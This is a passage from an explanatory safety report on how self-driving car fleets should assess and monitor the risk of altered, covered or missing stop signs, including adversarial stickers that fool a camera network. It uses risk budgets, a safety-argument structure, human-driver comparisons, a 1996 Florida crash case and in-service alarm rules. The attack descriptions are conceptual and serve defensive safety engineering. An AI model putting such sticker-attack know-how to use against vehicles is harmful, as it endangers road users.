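Autoware's planner required 1.2 metres of clearance from any object. In another simulation, it stopped about 10 metres before cardboard boxes well outside a clear lane and was still stopped half an hour later. The team recreated this scene in a car park with a box and a rubbish bin. For safety, a person drove the car while the team recorded lidar data, and the planner's output was to stop in every recorded frame. The flaw would therefore probably affect a real car running that software, though commercial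 planners may use different rules.

One of the nine flaws looked like a programming error. The other eight came from generous safety margins and cautious assumptions about other road users' intentions. Reducing the margins could make collisions more likely, so Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting them to the situation, for instance by accepting less clearance at low speed. A car that can pass a box at walking pace is much harder to strand and can still stop if the box moves.

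Developers also need a guided search to find such flaws. An ordinary test generator found none of the nine in repeated 24-hour runs, while PlanFuzz needed 46 seconds on average.

A comparison of measures should include the harm from stops that an attacker deliberately triggers. Suppose the invented fleet gets a sticker detector that makes a car brake hard whenever it suspects an altered sign. Conflicts from a sticker that hides the stop sign fall from 12 to one. A false alarm at the junction does little harm because the car should stop there anyway. But somebody could put a conspicuous pattern on a speed limit sign along a fast road, causing 200 of the fleet's cars to brake hard before anyone removes it. If 2% of those stops lead to a conflict with a following vehicle, the pattern causes four conflicts.

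An attacker can choose either sticker, so the developer should judge the detector by the worse result, four conflicts rather than one. The second sticker is probably also easier to make, since it only has to look suspicious. If the car instead slows gently and checks its map, and only one suspicion in 1,000 leads to a conflict, the pattern on the fast road causes 0.2 conflicts. The hazard record needs a separate entry for needless braking, with its own break-even rate, because a measure that reduces the risk from missed signs can increase the risk from needless braking.

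## Accepting the remaining risk and monitoring it in service

When every risk has a rate, the developer can decide on release by comparing the total expected harm with the acceptance criterion. For the invented fleet, the criterion permits 0.5 conflicts a year, and natural conditions leave 0.3 of these for attacks. With the map check and removal within a day, each altered sign adds 0.01 expected conflicts, so the fleet meets the criterion only if people alter no more than 30 signs a year. No test can establish that they will stay within that limit, so whoever approves the release is relying on a judgement about people's behaviour as well as on test results. A named person should sign that judgement and give reasons. The approval should be reviewed when conditions change, for example when the number of cars passing each junction doubles.

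The developer also can't allot the whole margin of 0.3 conflicts to altered signs. If it reserves 0.1 for needless braking and 0.1 for attacks nobody has thought of yet, 0.1 remains, which allows ten altered signs a year. That allowance depends on prompt inspection and would fall to two and a half signs a year if crews took four days to remove an alteration. An operator that cuts its inspection budget therefore weakens its safety case.

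The developer can add a limit that doesn't depend on how often attacks happen, such as a maximum of 0.05 expected conflicts from any one altered sign. The car would pass with the map check but fail without it, when each altered sign is expected to cause 12 conflicts. The 0.05 figure is arbitrary, but with such a limit, a developer can't excuse a disastrous attack by calling it rare.

### The safety argument for the stop sign

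The argument builds on the two coverage claims, one for natural and one for induced conditions, and extends them from missed signs to harm:

- **Conclusion:** missed stops at the fleet's junctions do not pose an unreasonable risk, provided that people alter no more than ten signs a year.
  - **Natural claim:** natural conditions cause at most 0.2 conflicts a year.
    - Evidence: about 3 million representative approaches without a missed stop, and traffic counts showing that 2% of missed stops would lead to a conflict.
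  - **Induced claim:** an altered, covered or missing sign at a mapped junction causes at most 0.01 expected conflicts.
    - Evidence: inspection of the software rule that the camera can't cancel a mapped stop, tests of the whole car without a usable sign, attacks designed against the complete system, and records of how quickly crews restore signs.

The developer can test most of the induced claim without stickers. With a safety driver on board, engineers switch off sign recognition and count how often the car still stops. They repeat the test while feeding the planner a false speed limit. If there are no failures in 3,000 approaches, the rule of three puts the miss rate below one in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

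Those approaches should cover every junction the fleet uses, because an attacker would pick a junction where the map is wrong. If each junction had 50 approaches a day, the fleet's 10 million approaches a year would come from about 550 junctions, which is few enough to check.

The argument also has to state what it assumes about the attacker:

| Assumption | Reason for accepting it | What would overturn it |
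|---|---|---|
| The attacker may have a copy of the network and may do anything to the sign | This is the worst case, and the map rule doesn't use the sign | Nothing, unless the map rule changes |
| The attacker does not falsify the car's position at the same time | The car compares its satellite position with its wheels and with landmarks | A published attack that defeats the comparison |
| The attacker cannot change the fleet's map | The security team's assessment of the map servers | A break-in or a new vulnerability |
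| People alter at most ten of the fleet's signs a year | Judgement, with no confirmed sticker attack in public traffic so far | Three confirmed cases in one month |

The last assumption is the weakest. If attacks came independently at an average of ten a year, about 5% of months would have three or more. Three cases in a month would therefore be a good reason to reopen the judgement, but not proof that it was wrong.

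### At least as safe as a human driver

The developer still has to justify the criterion of 0.5 conflicts, usually by comparison with human driving. The UN's new rules require a driverless system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A UN official told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027 (The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

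*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds a similar baseline in two older sets of rules, UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU's rules on automated driving. Only the EU rules tie their criteria to the system's operational design domain. The review also finds it unclear how a developer should address anything beyond net accident statistics.

Altered signs expose that gap because human drivers and automated cars fail under different conditions. A missing sign can contribute to a fatal crash for human drivers. Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, three 18-year-olds drove into a rural junction in Hillsborough County, Florida, and a lorry with priority hit their car and killed them. Investigators found the stop sign lying on the ground.

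Three young people who admitted stealing about 20 other signs denied touching this one. A jury convicted them of manslaughter in 1997, and the judge sentenced each to 15 years in prison, but they stayed free on bail during their appeals. Davis (2001) explained for the appeal court in *Miller v. State* that no direct evidence linked them to the sign. The court reversed the manslaughter convictions because of the prosecutor's closing remarks and ordered a new trial. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2001, according to the National Registry of Exonerations.

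Nobody established how the sign came down. The prosecution's expert thought somebody had pulled it out, and the defence's expert thought something had pushed it over. One witness had seen a lorry reversing towards the sign the day before the crash, and found the sign down when he returned from lunch. The case is therefore not a confirmed example of deliberate interference. Even on the prosecution's account, the three wanted the sign for themselves and weren't trying to make drivers miss it, so its absence would count as a natural condition, like graffiti.

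It is still a useful test of the human baseline. Most drivers who passed the fallen sign came to no harm, perhaps because some knew the junction and others met no crossing traffic. A fleet with a map might have done better than they did. With an optimised sticker, the comparison reverses:

| Condition | Careful driver new to the junction | Car with a camera only | Car with a camera and a map |
|---|---|---|---|
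| Sign missing or covered | May not realise that the other road has priority | Probably fails to stop | Stops |
| Optimised sticker | Sees a stop sign with a sticker on it, and stops | May fail to stop | Stops |
| Poster that the network takes for a stop sign | Ignores it | May brake | May brake |

These entries are judgements, but they show why "people get fooled too" is a poor defence of the sticker result. Crash statistics for human drivers include some harm from missing signs but essentially none from patterns that only a network misreads, so the developer cannot use them to justify accepting harm from such patterns.

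An average can also hide who bears the risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that acceptable safety takes more than a lower net risk than human driving, and lists risk transfer among the complications. A fleet might protect its passengers from drunk drivers while exposing people on the crossing road to a new kind of collision. The comparison also depends on the period it covers. If one altered sign can do as much harm as 60 years of natural conditions, the fleet could look safer than human drivers for decades and far worse in a single year.

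Matching the human baseline may not satisfy the public either. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people found automated cars acceptable only if the cars were substantially safer than human drivers. It is best to treat the human baseline as a minimum for the whole fleet and to check separately each induced condition that a careful driver would handle easily.

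### Easier ways to hide a sign

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an attacker can hide a stop sign more easily by putting a bag over it, covering it with a picture of another sign or knocking it over than by using an optimised pattern. None of these simpler attacks requires any knowledge of machine learning. A sign on the ground is also equally well hidden in any light and from any angle, while a subtle pattern may not work on the car's network at all.

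Gilmer and colleagues criticise research that presents resistance to tiny image changes as a security measure, though they accept that there may be other reasons to study such changes. A self-driving car must already cope with signs that have blown down, junctions with missing signs, and pedestrians in T-shirts printed with road signs. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less well.

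This is a strong argument about where to spend money first, but patterns can still cause harm. Gilmer and colleagues note that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may last longer before anyone detects it. Without the map check, a missing sign that someone replaces after one day would cause 50 × 1 × 0.2 = 10 conflicts in the invented fleet. A sticker that works only 30% of the time but stays up for 30 days would cause 90, unless an early collision led somebody to remove it. The sticker does more harm if it stays up more than about 3.3 times as long as the sign is missing.

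In principle, many people have a reason to report a missing stop sign, because it endangers every driver. An adversarial sticker may go unreported because it might affect only the cars that use one network, and everyone else sees a slightly marked stop sign. Once somebody publishes a working pattern, people in other cities can also print it and use it against the same model without understanding how it works.

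The evidence for each of these points has limits. In the rooftop tests by Wang and colleagues, a pattern that worked on a car worked on every run, but most patterns never worked. People don't reliably report obvious damage. At least 11 witnesses in the Florida trial had noticed the fallen sign in the 24 hours before the crash but didn't report it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997).

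The developer should therefore deal with the missing sign first. A map that makes the car stop when the sign is missing will also make it stop when a sticker hides the sign, whereas hardening the network doesn't help when the sign is missing. Patterns that create a false sign still need separate analysis.

### What road authorities, police and the law can do

Road authorities control how long an altered sign stays up. They can inspect signs under headlights at night as well as by day, replace damaged ones quickly and tell map suppliers when they move or remove one. A painted stop line or a warning sign gives drivers and cars a second cue, though people can tamper with that too. Investigators in Florida found that a warning sign a tenth of a mile before the junction was missing one bolt and that its other bolt was partly unscrewed.

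A fleet can report damaged or missing signs. If 50 of its cars pass a junction each day at even intervals, one arrives about every half hour and can report a missing sign automatically. This would also benefit human drivers, provided that the road authority acts on the reports. The county engineer responsible for the Tampa area estimated in 1997 that a quarter of all signs were eventually damaged by vandals, knocked down or stolen, so an authority could receive many reports.

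Police can preserve an altered sign, photograph it from the car's approach and ask the operator for its recordings. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that investigators may need the manufacturer's help to obtain and interpret a vehicle's data, and that many lack training in automated systems. The new UN rules require cars to have a system that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight (UN News, 2026). For this hazard, the record should include the camera image of the sign, because a log entry of "no sign detected" doesn't show whether the sign had a sticker on it.

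Courts can punish interference, but prosecutors may find it hard to prove who did it. The Florida convictions rested on circumstantial evidence and were later overturned. In a sticker case, prosecutors might also have to show that the pattern, not a weakness in the car, caused the crash. The Florida prosecutor hoped the convictions would deter others, while a lawyer from the public defender's office called the case useless as a deterrent. The developer shouldn't lower its estimate of attacks because of a criminal penalty unless it has evidence that the penalty deters people.

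### Monitoring rules

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers the operation phase, including what to observe in service and how to evaluate and resolve issues. The EU's rules on automated driving add in-service monitoring and reporting, which uses data from the road to check whether a system remains safe. For induced conditions, the developer has to look at individual places, because a fleet average can hide a local attack.

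Suppose the camera alone misses one mapped stop sign in 10,000 approaches, but the car still stops almost every time because the sign is on the map. The hypothetical fleet then records about 1,000 camera misses a year. A sticker that hides one sign from the camera in 30% of approaches for four days adds 60 misses, a 6% rise in the yearly count that a bad winter could also cause. At that junction, however, the sticker raises the rate of camera misses from one every 200 days to 15 a day.

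A simple rule is to raise an alarm when cameras miss the same mapped sign twice within 24 hours. If natural misses were independent, the roughly 550 junctions would together produce about five false alarms a year. The real number will be higher because low sun and overgrown hedges cause misses to cluster, but those places need attention anyway. With the 30% sticker, the second miss comes after about seven approaches on average, or just over three hours. A sticker that works only 5% of the time has about a 72% chance of triggering the alarm on its first day.

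| Observation | First response | Further action |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras miss the same mapped sign twice within 24 hours | Slow the cars there and inspect the site the same day, in headlights if the misses occurred at night | If the sign is altered, preserve it, tell the road authority and police, and search recent images for the same pattern elsewhere |
| Several cars detect a stop sign that is not on the map | Have a person check the images | Add a real sign to the map, or ask the authority to remove a false one |
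| Camera, lidar or radar disagree repeatedly at one place | Compare recordings from different cars | Inspect the place, or the car if the problem moves with it |
| Satellite position disagrees with wheels and landmarks | Slow down and stop relying on the satellite position | If several cars report it, suspend driving in the area, because the map protects only a car that knows where it is |
| Somebody publishes a working attack | Check within days whether the hazard record covers it, and test it on the released software | Restrict the function if the whole car fails; if only the camera fails, inspect signs more often and review the allowance of ten |

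Publication is the only one of these triggers that can give a warning before anything happens on the road. The team should test the published method as well as the published pattern, because a pattern designed for another company's network may fail where the same method would succeed. Bennett Jones reports that systems under the new UN framework can't rely on self-modifying, real-time learning, so the cars can't learn to recognise a new sticker as they drive. Retraining will take time, and the developer may have to lower speeds or close some routes until it has tested and released an update.

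Each rule needs an owner, a deadline and a condition for lifting the restriction. Without that condition, the operator may leave a junction closed indefinitely or reopen it because customers complain. The rules should also specify the smallest adequate restriction, since an attacker can exploit an excessive one to disrupt the service.

Most of these alarms need an independent reference. A car with only a camera can't report a sign it failed to detect, so the absence of alarms at an unmapped junction is not evidence that the car detected the signs there. This is another reason to keep the fleet away from such junctions.

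### Signs of a weak analysis

An assessor can begin by asking for the worst result under natural conditions and the worst result under attack. If the developer can supply only one of these, or an average of the two, the analysis is incomplete. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues propose 50 audit requirements, including one that a system stay within an allowed worst-case error. That requirement can cover both weather and adversarial attacks, and they highly recommend it at all four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels.

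Other warning signs are easy to find in the documents:

- The developer infers a low attack rate from an empty incident record, without estimating what share of attacks it would have recognised.
- A feasibility rating appears where the calculation needs a probability.
- The safety file assumes that nobody can falsify the car's position, while the security file rates the same attack as easy.
- The team tested optimised stickers but never covered the sign with a bag or removed it.
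- A defence performs better against a stronger attacker, for example one with full access to the network. Gilmer and colleagues call this *hardness inversion*. A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so the result suggests that the stronger attack was badly run. They note that later work found 18 published defences less robust than first reported.
- The developer compares the fleet with human drivers only on average, and never asks how a careful driver would respond to the altered sign.
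- Several attacks each use the whole remaining margin.
- The developer attributes every missed sign to an attacker, which keeps the natural claim intact.
- A monitoring rule tells staff to "investigate anomalies" but gives no threshold or deadline.

The assessor can check the last point by choosing one junction and asking the operator to show what would happen if two cars missed its sign that afternoon. The operator should be able to name who would receive the alarm, say when someone would reach the site, and explain how the other cars would drive until then.
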